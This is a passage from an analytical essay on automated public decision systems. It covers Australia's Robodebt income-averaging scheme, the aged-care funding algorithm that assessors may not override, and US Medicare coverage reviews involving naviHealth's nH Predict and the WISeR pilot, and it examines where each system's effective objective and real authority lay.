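Some staff objected early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward untested. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. Taylor told a supervisor, a help desk and two directors, and in January 2017 wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (top civil servant) of Human Services. The royal commission found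 that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns.

By then the problem was public. In September 2016 Human Services had expanded from a trial of around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers ran many stories of false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, and identified averaging as the source of the errors. Tudge had some of the practical problems fixed but kept averaging and still left recipients to disprove the debts.

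Human Services had still not obtained its own legal advice. An acting secretary asked for some in January 2017, but the royal commission found that Campbell told officials to stop working on it for fear of what the Commonwealth Ombudsman might learn. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had just begun an inquiry. Campbell also decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver a nearly finished report that criticized the scheme.

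The Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice and supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which said that Human Services could use averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet their concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers and officials then cited the report against critics, which helped to protect a scheme that the investigation might have ended.

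People could also challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they could work out how Human Services had calculated it. Several tribunal members accepted that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and on 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that relying on it was unlawful. Human Services complied with each decision, usually by finding other evidence of income, but went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, which would have risked a ruling from the tribunal's higher level. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

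One tribunal decision did prompt Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, in 2018. In August, the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. Social Services never had the draft finalized and did not act on it.

### The court cases and their aftermath

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a judgment. Government lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who replied in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government then settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the minister announced that Human Services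 would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Human Services had continued averaging for 32 months after the tribunal decision of March 2017.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund the roughly A$750 million it had collected from about 381,000 people and to cancel what remained of the debts. A judge approved a A$112 million settlement of a class action on their behalf in 2021. Documents from the royal commission later gave recipients grounds to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside their powers and harmed people. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the Federal Court approved this second settlement in June 2026.

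Of that sum, A$475 million is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share the compensation and that payments are due to start before the end of 2026. Eligible people can take a fixed payment, which is A$1,000 or A$1,750 depending on whether the government took money from them, or ask for an individual assessment. Relatives and others close to someone who died can claim if a false debt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

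Investigators have reached different conclusions about individuals. The Public Service Commissioner found in 2024 that Campbell had breached the rules for public servants 12 times, including by failing to seek legal advice and by creating a culture that prevented scrutiny (The New Daily, 2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people, and a deputy commissioner found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigation cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not admit key statements they had made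 to investigators.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them about automated decisions. One asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people could seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The other proposed that a new or existing body monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. According to Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, the government accepted 56 of the recommendations in full or in principle.

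Publishing the averaging rule in 2015 would have helped, since a welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw quickly. But many people had spotted it by early 2017, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. Some of the less technical recommendations might have done more, such as requiring officials to attach legal advice to the proposals they circulate to Cabinet ministers, and having tribunals publish first-level social security decisions that raise important points of law or policy.

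### Wrong goal in the software, or a goal that people chose?

Robodebt can look like a case of software with the wrong goal, because its target variable was average income, a poor proxy for what people earned in a particular fortnight. Two officials who developed the idea thought the law allowed averaging, and the royal commission found no evidence that they knew otherwise when they first proposed it. The online system also had ordinary faults that sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) reported him saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

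The scheme's history offers a rough test of whether automation caused the false debts, because Human Services changed the degree of automation and kept the averaging rule. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version and used averaging far more than the department had before. In 2017 Tudge required a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. Human Services also suspended averaging that February for people who had received a letter but had not started or finished their review, and resumed it in August. The false debts came from averaging and from making recipients disprove the result, whether a person or a computer did the calculation.

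Officials could not simply have given the software a better target. The tax office did not hold each person's fortnightly earnings, so an accurate calculation needed payslips or a request to the employer. Collecting this information would have brought back the work the scheme was supposed to save. The royal commission concluded that Campbell knew the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging.

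Everyone involved would probably have preferred accurate debts if these had brought in as much money, so false debts were a side effect by Leah Libresco Sargeant's test. But officials had to choose between accuracy and the savings, and they repeatedly chose the savings, even after lawyers and tribunal members had told them what was wrong. The scheme's effective objective was to recover as much as possible at little administrative cost, with recipients bearing the risk of error.

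It is harder to settle how much of this ministers chose. They set the savings target, but officials had removed references to averaging from the proposal that Cabinet approved. The royal commission accepted that Marise Payne, then Minister for Human Services, was entitled to rely on the proposal's assurances. It was more critical of Morrison, who had signed a brief saying that the law needed to change and did not ask why the Cabinet proposal said it did not. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption investigation attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Clearing him of corruption does not contradict the commission's criticism that he failed to ask an obvious question.

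Ignorance is a much weaker excuse after January 2017, when newspapers were explaining how averaging worked. Justice Beach, who approved the 2026 settlement with the royal commission's evidence available, called the scheme "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". Murphy had reached the more forgiving view before much of that evidence was public. The second reading is the better one for most of the time the scheme ran. The software carried out a goal that senior people had chosen, using a rule they kept after learning what it did.

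### The five questions

1. **What was the declared purpose?** The government said that it was recovering overpayments and protecting the integrity of the welfare system.
2. **Which item would have changed the decisions?** The rule that averaged income proved a debt unless the recipient disproved it. A smaller savings target would probably have changed them too, by leaving officers time to check with employers.
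3. **Who saw the problem?** Recipients, Taylor and other staff, lawyers at Social Services, welfare charities and members of the tribunal all saw it.
4. **Who had authority to change that item?** Campbell could stop and restart averaging, since the Public Service Commissioner found her responsible for its resumption in 2017. Tudge believed that the Cabinet decision bound him, though he could have taken the problem to senior colleagues. Tribunal members could set aside a debt but could not withdraw the rule.
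5. **What did change it?** Two people sued in the Federal Court, and the government dropped the rule after its own Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

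## Australia's aged-care assessments: a formula that assessors may not override

Since 1 November 2025, a formula has set how much public money an older Australian can receive for care at home. Unlike Robodebt, the system still relies on a trained assessor to interview each person, sometimes for up to three hours. The assessor enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the software returns a funding level that the assessor has no legal power to change.

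The money comes from the Support at Home programme. It has eight levels for people who need continuing help, each with a quarterly budget (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2026). When the programme began, these budgets ranged from about A$11,000 a year at level 1 to about A$78,000 a year at level 8. There are also three short-term categories, including one for people with three months or less to live. A second algorithm in the same tool sets the person's priority for receiving the money.

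Outside organizations carry out the assessments. The department awarded them A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An assessor conducts the interview, and an official called an assessment delegate makes the legal decision.

### From answers to a funding level

The tool contains 11 clinical instruments, which are standard tests and questionnaires that researchers have validated. A 2023 trial of the tool used scales for incontinence and depression, a mobility test and two cognition tests, one designed for Indigenous Australians. Assessors don't give everyone all 11, because many apply only to people who meet certain criteria.

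The algorithm then works in three layers, according to talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law:

1. It identifies the person's functional abilities, such as whether they can wash and dress.
2. It considers how well the person's needs are already being met, for example by a daughter who lives nearby.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and similar help.

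The third layer uses regression equations. Regression is a statistical method for estimating from past cases how much each factor contributes to an outcome. With invented factors and weights, such an equation might be

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{falls} + 0.3 \times \text{incontinence} + 0.9 \times \text{dementia}$$

where each factor is 1 if the person has the problem and 0 otherwise. Suppose a score of 1 or more moves someone up a level. A man with falls and incontinence scores 0.8 and stays where he is. If the weight on falls were 0.7, he would score 1.0 and move up. His assessor can make sure that the falls are on record but can't change how much they count.

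Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts used assessment answers to score how much support a person would need. On that account, the equations are meant to predict experts' estimates of need rather than a measured result, such as whether people with a given budget manage to stay at home. The article adds that there are no studies of how well the assessments predict the services people use or how they fare.

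HelloCare (2025) reports that the department insists the tool is not artificial intelligence because it follows rules set out in law. But the government put only the first two layers of the calculation in the Aged Care Rules 2025 and left out the regression equations. A family with the Rules and a copy of the answers could follow only part of the calculation.

In an email on 19 October 2025, thirteen days before the launch, an official discussed one of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", and that the formula for funding nursing homes was just as transparent. This is a fair point about the mathematics, since anyone with the equations can trace how an answer affects the result, but it did not help people who had no access to them.

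Changing one thing at a time, as with the invented benefits office, shows what affects a person's level. If an assessor writes notes about a woman's fear of falling at night, her level stays the same, because the algorithm does not use free text. Her level also stays the same if the assessor tells a manager that level 3 is far too low for her. It may rise if the assessor changes the answer to a scored question. The effective objective is to give the same level to people with the same recorded answers. Whether those people have the same needs depends on the questions and the weights.

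### How assessors lost the override

An override is a staff member's power to replace an algorithm's output in a single case. In April 2025, the Department of Health and Aged Care published its *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), which included a section 81-10 on funding levels for continuing home support. In May, the department issued a guide that allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, HelloCare reports. Officials later concluded that the final version of section 81-10 ruled out any adjustment.

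Released emails and talking points show the department's reasoning. Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, a delegate decides a person's level but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. Rachel Blackwood, a senior official, explained this in an email on 14 October 2025 to Greg Pugh, who ran the division responsible for home support. By the end of the month, the department was describing the criteria in section 81-10 as "prescriptive" in its talking points, which meant that a delegate could not approve a continuing level different from the tool's. The department told assessment organizations that it had "clear legal guidance". When it released the emails, it blacked out the passages it considered legally privileged.

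The department planned to issue a revised assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the launch. In an accompanying message, it told assessors not to use the override function to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. The function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it to recommend nursing-home care or one of the short-term categories. Anyone who used it had to enter a reason.

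The department also planned to monitor overrides from the first day and to raise improper ones with assessment organizations when managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted, but an organization with a five-year government contract still has good reason to make sure its staff follow the rules on overrides.

Officials prepared answers to the objections they expected. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and the suggested answer was that assessors would still use clinical judgment in completing the questionnaire. Another was whether assessors could override the result for Indigenous people. The suggested answer was no, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate instruments.

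Pugh gave senators a different history at a hearing in April 2026, described in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. He said the decision to remove the override was "made by government", and the committee heard that this happened in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the guide of May 2025 contradicted a decision that was already about a year old. Its writers may not have known about the decision, or the budget may have settled the use of an algorithm only in general terms, and officials worked out later what the Rules meant for overrides. Either way, official guidance permitted assessors to make adjustments less than six months before the ban began.

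Senator David Pocock asked at the same hearing what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that they checked whether the assessor had filled in the tool properly. Atkinson said the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person. The free-text notes help the assessor write a support plan, which covers how the person might use the money.

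Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Here the delegate has formal authority, because section 78 makes the level the delegate's decision. Real authority lies mostly with whoever writes the criteria and sets the weights. Assessors also have some because they enter the answers, and the department has relied on this when defending the tool. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticized the department for forbidding assessors to correct mistakes and then blaming them for what they had entered.

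### What the trials tested

The department often defends the algorithm by saying it is based on more than 22,000 assessments, which came from a three-month national trial that began in April 2023. The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data, and released the consultants' report along with the emails.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the 22,002 assessments were good enough for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system before it affected anyone's funding. They did not review the modelling, and they wrote that it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They also wrote that the department's freedom to keep a human decision-maker was an important consideration in forming their opinion. The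 department later gave up that freedom in continuing home support.

The review also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants (about 660 people) had completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression. Most of the others probably did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors gave very few cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. If the equations gave weight to these conditions, the trial provided relatively few cases for estimating that weight.

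The department later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). This larger sample could have filled the gaps that Taylor Fry found. But it does not show whether the formula gives the right answer for people it fits badly, unless someone compares the formula's results with an independent judgment of what those people need.

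Critics have said that nobody tested the algorithm. The Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a parliamentary hearing that the department never trialled it before the rollout, and The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials said there had been no consultation on the final version. This is compatible with the department's figures, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for building an algorithm. In a smaller trial in 2022, assessors practised on actors and could override the result. Neither trial seems to have tested the arrangement that began in November 2025, in which the final algorithm set the level and nobody in the assessment could change it.

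In a useful and fairly inexpensive test, experienced assessors could have recorded the level they would choose for each of a few thousand people before seeing the tool's, and a separate panel could have examined the cases where the two were far apart. The disagreements would have shown which kinds of people the formula treated differently than assessors would, though not, on their own, who was right.

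### Consistency and exceptional cases

The government's main argument is that the old system was unfair. Pugh told senators that assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs received vastly different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of packages were approved at the highest of the four old levels, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people received more than they needed, and pointed to the A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the old programme.

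Some jurisdictions have older and sicker residents, but only a very large difference in health would explain the gap between them. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave a package unspent if no local provider has staff available or if they are saving for a bad year.

A formula makes similar assessments produce similar results, but that consistency is valuable only if the questions and weights capture the differences that matter. A rule that put everyone on level 3 would also be consistent. The American health-risk score applied its formula consistently but missed differences that mattered. Nobody has yet published a comparable check of the Australian tool.

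Open Forum argues that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Suppose each instrument misclassified 5% of people, independently of the others. Someone who took all 11 would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 0.43$$

of at least one error. That sounds alarming, but most people take fewer than 11, and with three the chance is about 14%. A single error also need not change the funding level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A human assessor who relied on the same instruments would inherit the same errors. The argument is a good reason to measure how often the final level is wrong, but it does not show that the algorithm does worse than a person.

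A stronger objection concerns exceptional cases. Any formula estimated from thousands of people will fit common conditions better than rare ones. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) objects on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement and can progress quickly. A level that suits someone at the interview may be too low two months later. In October 2025, according to the National Audit Office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days. An assessor who knows the disease could allow for its likely course, but the formula can do so only if its designers built that in.

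People who held packages under the old programme were not reassessed when it ended, so some learned only later which level the formula would assign them. The person who started the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a partner with a brain tumour who had been on the third of the four old levels. After a reassessment, the algorithm placed the partner on the third of the eight new levels, and the couple could no longer afford physiotherapy. The account doesn't show which level would have been right, but the assessor could not have changed it in any case.

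Assessors who meet a struggling family have many reasons to raise a level and few to lower one, so overrides would probably increase spending per person. Because the government's budget is limited, other people would then wait longer. This is a strong reason to restrict overrides but a weaker reason to ban them. The department had already arranged to record the reason for every override and to monitor how organizations used them. It could have used those records to look for organizations that raised levels unusually often, and let the others make exceptions. Whether such exceptions would have improved decisions overall would need to be tested separately.

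### Reviews, a bill and the Ombudsman

Someone who disagrees with their level can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the notice. Pugh told the April hearing that it had registered about 800 requests since the launch and had finalized 181, of which 24 led to a different decision. The Aged Care Guide later gave a fuller breakdown:

| Outcome of review request | Number |
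|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed 132 of the 224 decisions they affirmed or altered, or about 59%. The first result was often unreliable in these cases, but the error rate among all assessments could be far lower, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. A reviewer bound by the same Rules can presumably correct a wrong answer but not an inappropriate weight. If so, a person whose answers are all accurate has little to gain from a review.

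On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April, and the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight and accessible reviews in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The health minister, Mark Butler, then announced a three-month review by the department, but it would not cover human oversight, according to Egan's *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (2026).

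In June the opposition's health spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override. As HelloCare (2026) describes it, assessors could change a result they considered inaccurate in their clinical judgment. Notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment. The Senate had passed the bill by early July, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. Rae promised that the government would design its own oversight over the winter, and the opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

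The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The petition's author accuses the government of blocking it there. The bill had not changed the law by 26 October, when the Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

Meanwhile the department had made it easier to correct the inputs. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a new function for editing a completed assessment. An expert criticized it as inefficient and as a way of avoiding deeper questions about the tool. Editing helps when an assessor has ticked the wrong box. But an assessor who can change the answers and not the result has a reason to distort the answers, like member B of the invented appeals panel. If assessors did this often, the department would also be refining the algorithm with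 unreliable data.

The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman criticised the public information for not explaining how answers produce results, and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt royal commission's two recommendations on automated decisions.

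On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. Reproducibility is a good standard for openness because an expert who can reproduce a result can also find which answers would have changed it.

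The Ombudsman's findings are about how the department ran and explained the system. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so the findings do not show whether most people get a suitable level. The Ombudsman did note that the department had relied on trials and consultations that involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

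The main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. How much this route helps will depend on who qualifies and whether the reviewer can depart from the formula or only recheck the answers. The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

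### The five questions

1. **What was the declared purpose?** The government said it wanted to allocate limited aged-care funding consistently and equitably, according to clinical need.
2. **Which item would have changed the decisions?** The criteria in section 81-10 and the weights in the regression equations would have changed them for everyone. A power to override would have changed only the cases in which a delegate used it.
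3. **Who saw the problem?** Assessors, older people and their families, charities and members of parliament all complained about it. Officials had prepared answers to some of the complaints before the launch.
4. **Who had authority to change that item?** The minister makes the Rules, and the department updates the algorithm. The Rules are not hard to revise, since the Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) was on its tenth compilation by August 2026. Assessors and delegates could change neither the criteria nor the weights.
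5. **What did change it?** Reviewers have corrected decisions for some people, and the editing function and the exceptional-circumstances route are further ways of doing so. No complaint, inquiry or bill had visibly corrected the objective by the time of the Ombudsman's report. The independent review could lead to that if the government acts on it by changing the criteria or the weights.

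## Medicare coverage reviews: staff targets and contractor pay

Australia's aged-care assessors may not overrule their formula, but in two American arrangements for reviewing medical care, clinicians officially make every refusal and software only advises them. The company naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need a nursing facility, and it gave its case managers a target of staying close to those estimates. In WISeR, a federal pilot that began in 2026, technology contractors review requests for certain treatments and earn money when they refuse one. The effective objective may therefore be found in a staff target or a contract, even if a clinician signs every refusal.

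Both arrangements are part of Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. About half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage instead, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member. The insurer must cover at least the same care as traditional Medicare, and it usually gains when its members use less care.

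### How nH Predict estimates a stay

After a stroke or a broken hip, many older people go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or therapy. The average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

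According to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, a case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation into the tool, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The tool finds similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need afterwards.

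The model predicts how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the hospital health-risk score, told the reporters that people also leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A model trained on such stays will count an early departure as a normal recovery.

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how naviHealth reviews care. Case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, are licensed nurses or therapists who can approve further care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to medical directors, who are physicians. About 1,500 of the case managers review continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.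 The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

The company does say that case managers use the tool to help set the date of the next review. This gives the prediction some influence even if no physician looks at it, because naviHealth considers at each review whether to stop paying. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date.

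In at least one case, a physician did look at the tool's prediction. In 2019 the tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in finding that Walter no longer qualified, and her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. Walter still could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed Walter for more than three weeks of care.

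### A margin of 1%

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth's target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

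Suppose a case manager has 30 patients and the tool predicts 17 days for each, or 510 days in total. The 1% margin is then 5.1 days for all 30 patients together. If one patient gets an infection and needs five more days, that uses up almost the whole margin. The case manager may still recommend an extension for someone else, but then has to make up the days by getting another patient out early.

The margin is also small compared with the errors one would expect in such predictions. naviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy by 2023, so suppose that the number of days patients need typically differs from the prediction by five days in either direction. Some of these errors cancel out. If they are independent, the typical error in the total for 30 patients is

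$$5 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 27 \text{ days},$$

which is more than five times the margin. Even if the predictions were right on average and every patient left on exactly the right day, the case manager would miss the target about 43% of the time.

The real margin may have been wider than this, because the 2023 target counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If naviHealth counted such a stay at its actual length, a patient predicted to stay 17 days who returned to hospital after four would have left the case manager 13 extra days for other patients.

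UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that it was based on company-wide data, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. Three former case managers gave a different account. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Three people may not be representative of the whole workforce, and the documents are better evidence that the target existed than of how much it changed decisions. Walter's case also came before UnitedHealth bought the company, so the target cannot explain every cut-off that matched a prediction.

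### Why effort moves to the measured task

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why a target like this can change how people work without anyone ordering them to ignore their judgment. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and chooses $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximize

$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2).$$

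Here $t_1$ could be the hours a case manager spends getting patients out by the predicted date, and $t_2$ the hours spent finding out who needs longer. The rewards per hour are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and $C$ is the burden of working, which depends only on total hours. Since an hour on either task is equally tiring, the case manager spends every hour on the one with the higher reward. An employer who can measure discharge dates but not careful assessment has to set $\alpha_2$ to zero, so if $\alpha_1$ is positive at all, the case manager spends every hour on getting patients out by the predicted date.

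Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people will do some work without a bonus, so a worker on a flat salary has no reason to neglect either a measured task or an unmeasured one. They showed that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to offer no bonus for the measured one. Their best-known example is teachers, who may neglect students' curiosity and creativity if their pay depends on test scores.

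The case managers were in a worse position than the teachers, because careful assessment could directly hurt their numbers. A case manager who took the time to discover that a patient needed another week then had seven more days to account for. Case managers also had little time to spare, and one usually had 27 patients and had 40 in a bad week.

The model's prediction depends on how much the target counted. If supervisors gave enough weight to the quality of assessments, case managers would have had a reason to keep doing them well. But Ross and Herman found that supervisors also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed. Another former case manager said that when patients won an appeal, a supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately so that naviHealth could review their cases again. A win might bring three or four more days. The company replied that a second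 denial can be legitimate, for example because someone has since installed a wheelchair ramp at the patient's home.

Shorter stays are not always bad for patients. Nursing homes have long had a financial reason to keep people, and most patients would rather be at home. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledges studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage members used less of this care and did as well as other patients or better. Under a target tied to recovery or to returns to hospital, case managers would have had to look for patients who could do well with less care. A discharge counted the same toward the length-of-stay target whether or not the patient was ready to go home.

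### The Senate's figures and the lawsuit

The Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Its refusal rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so stricter reviews in general do not explain the increase.

These figures are for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to pay before care begins. They do not measure how often naviHealth cut off stays that had already started, the subject of the 1% target. The insurer was also introducing other automated tools at the time. In early tests of one of them, refusals increased because, according to company minutes, reviewers were finding evidence they had previously missed. The Senate figures show that access to these facilities became much harder, but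 not that nH Predict was the reason.

In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's plans and relatives of members who had died sued the company in Minnesota. The law firm AGG's summary, *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, quotes their central allegation that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care. A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining claims concern whether the company kept the written promise in its contract with members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

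That question is narrower than the question of where the objective is located. Even if UnitedHealth proved that a physician made every refusal, the target could still have determined which patients the physicians saw and when. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's March *Order* (2026) nevertheless lets the plaintiffs investigate the incentives. UnitedHealth must hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors, going back to November 2017. It must also produce documents on the tool's design goals and any savings it projected when it bought naviHealth, but not the source code. The court deferred the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

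The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for plans that promised review by clinicians, so one measure of damages would be the overpayment rather than the cost of the care each person lost. UnitedHealth sought to use the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed it to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. An earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) shows that this deadline was for experts on whether the case can proceed as a class action. As of the September hearing, the court had not decided that question and had not found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

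### WISeR: paying contractors for refusals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced a pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) on 1 January 2026. Traditional Medicare had seldom required prior authorization, but the pilot applies it to services such as steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests. Doctors can instead treat the patient first, and the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

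CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) argues that paying for each service often leads to unnecessary treatment, and that Medicare Advantage plans have successfully used AI to reduce it. The first claim is hard to dispute. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, and a difference in the number of wounds is unlikely to explain that gap. Doctors have incentives too, and without review nobody checks them before the bill arrives.

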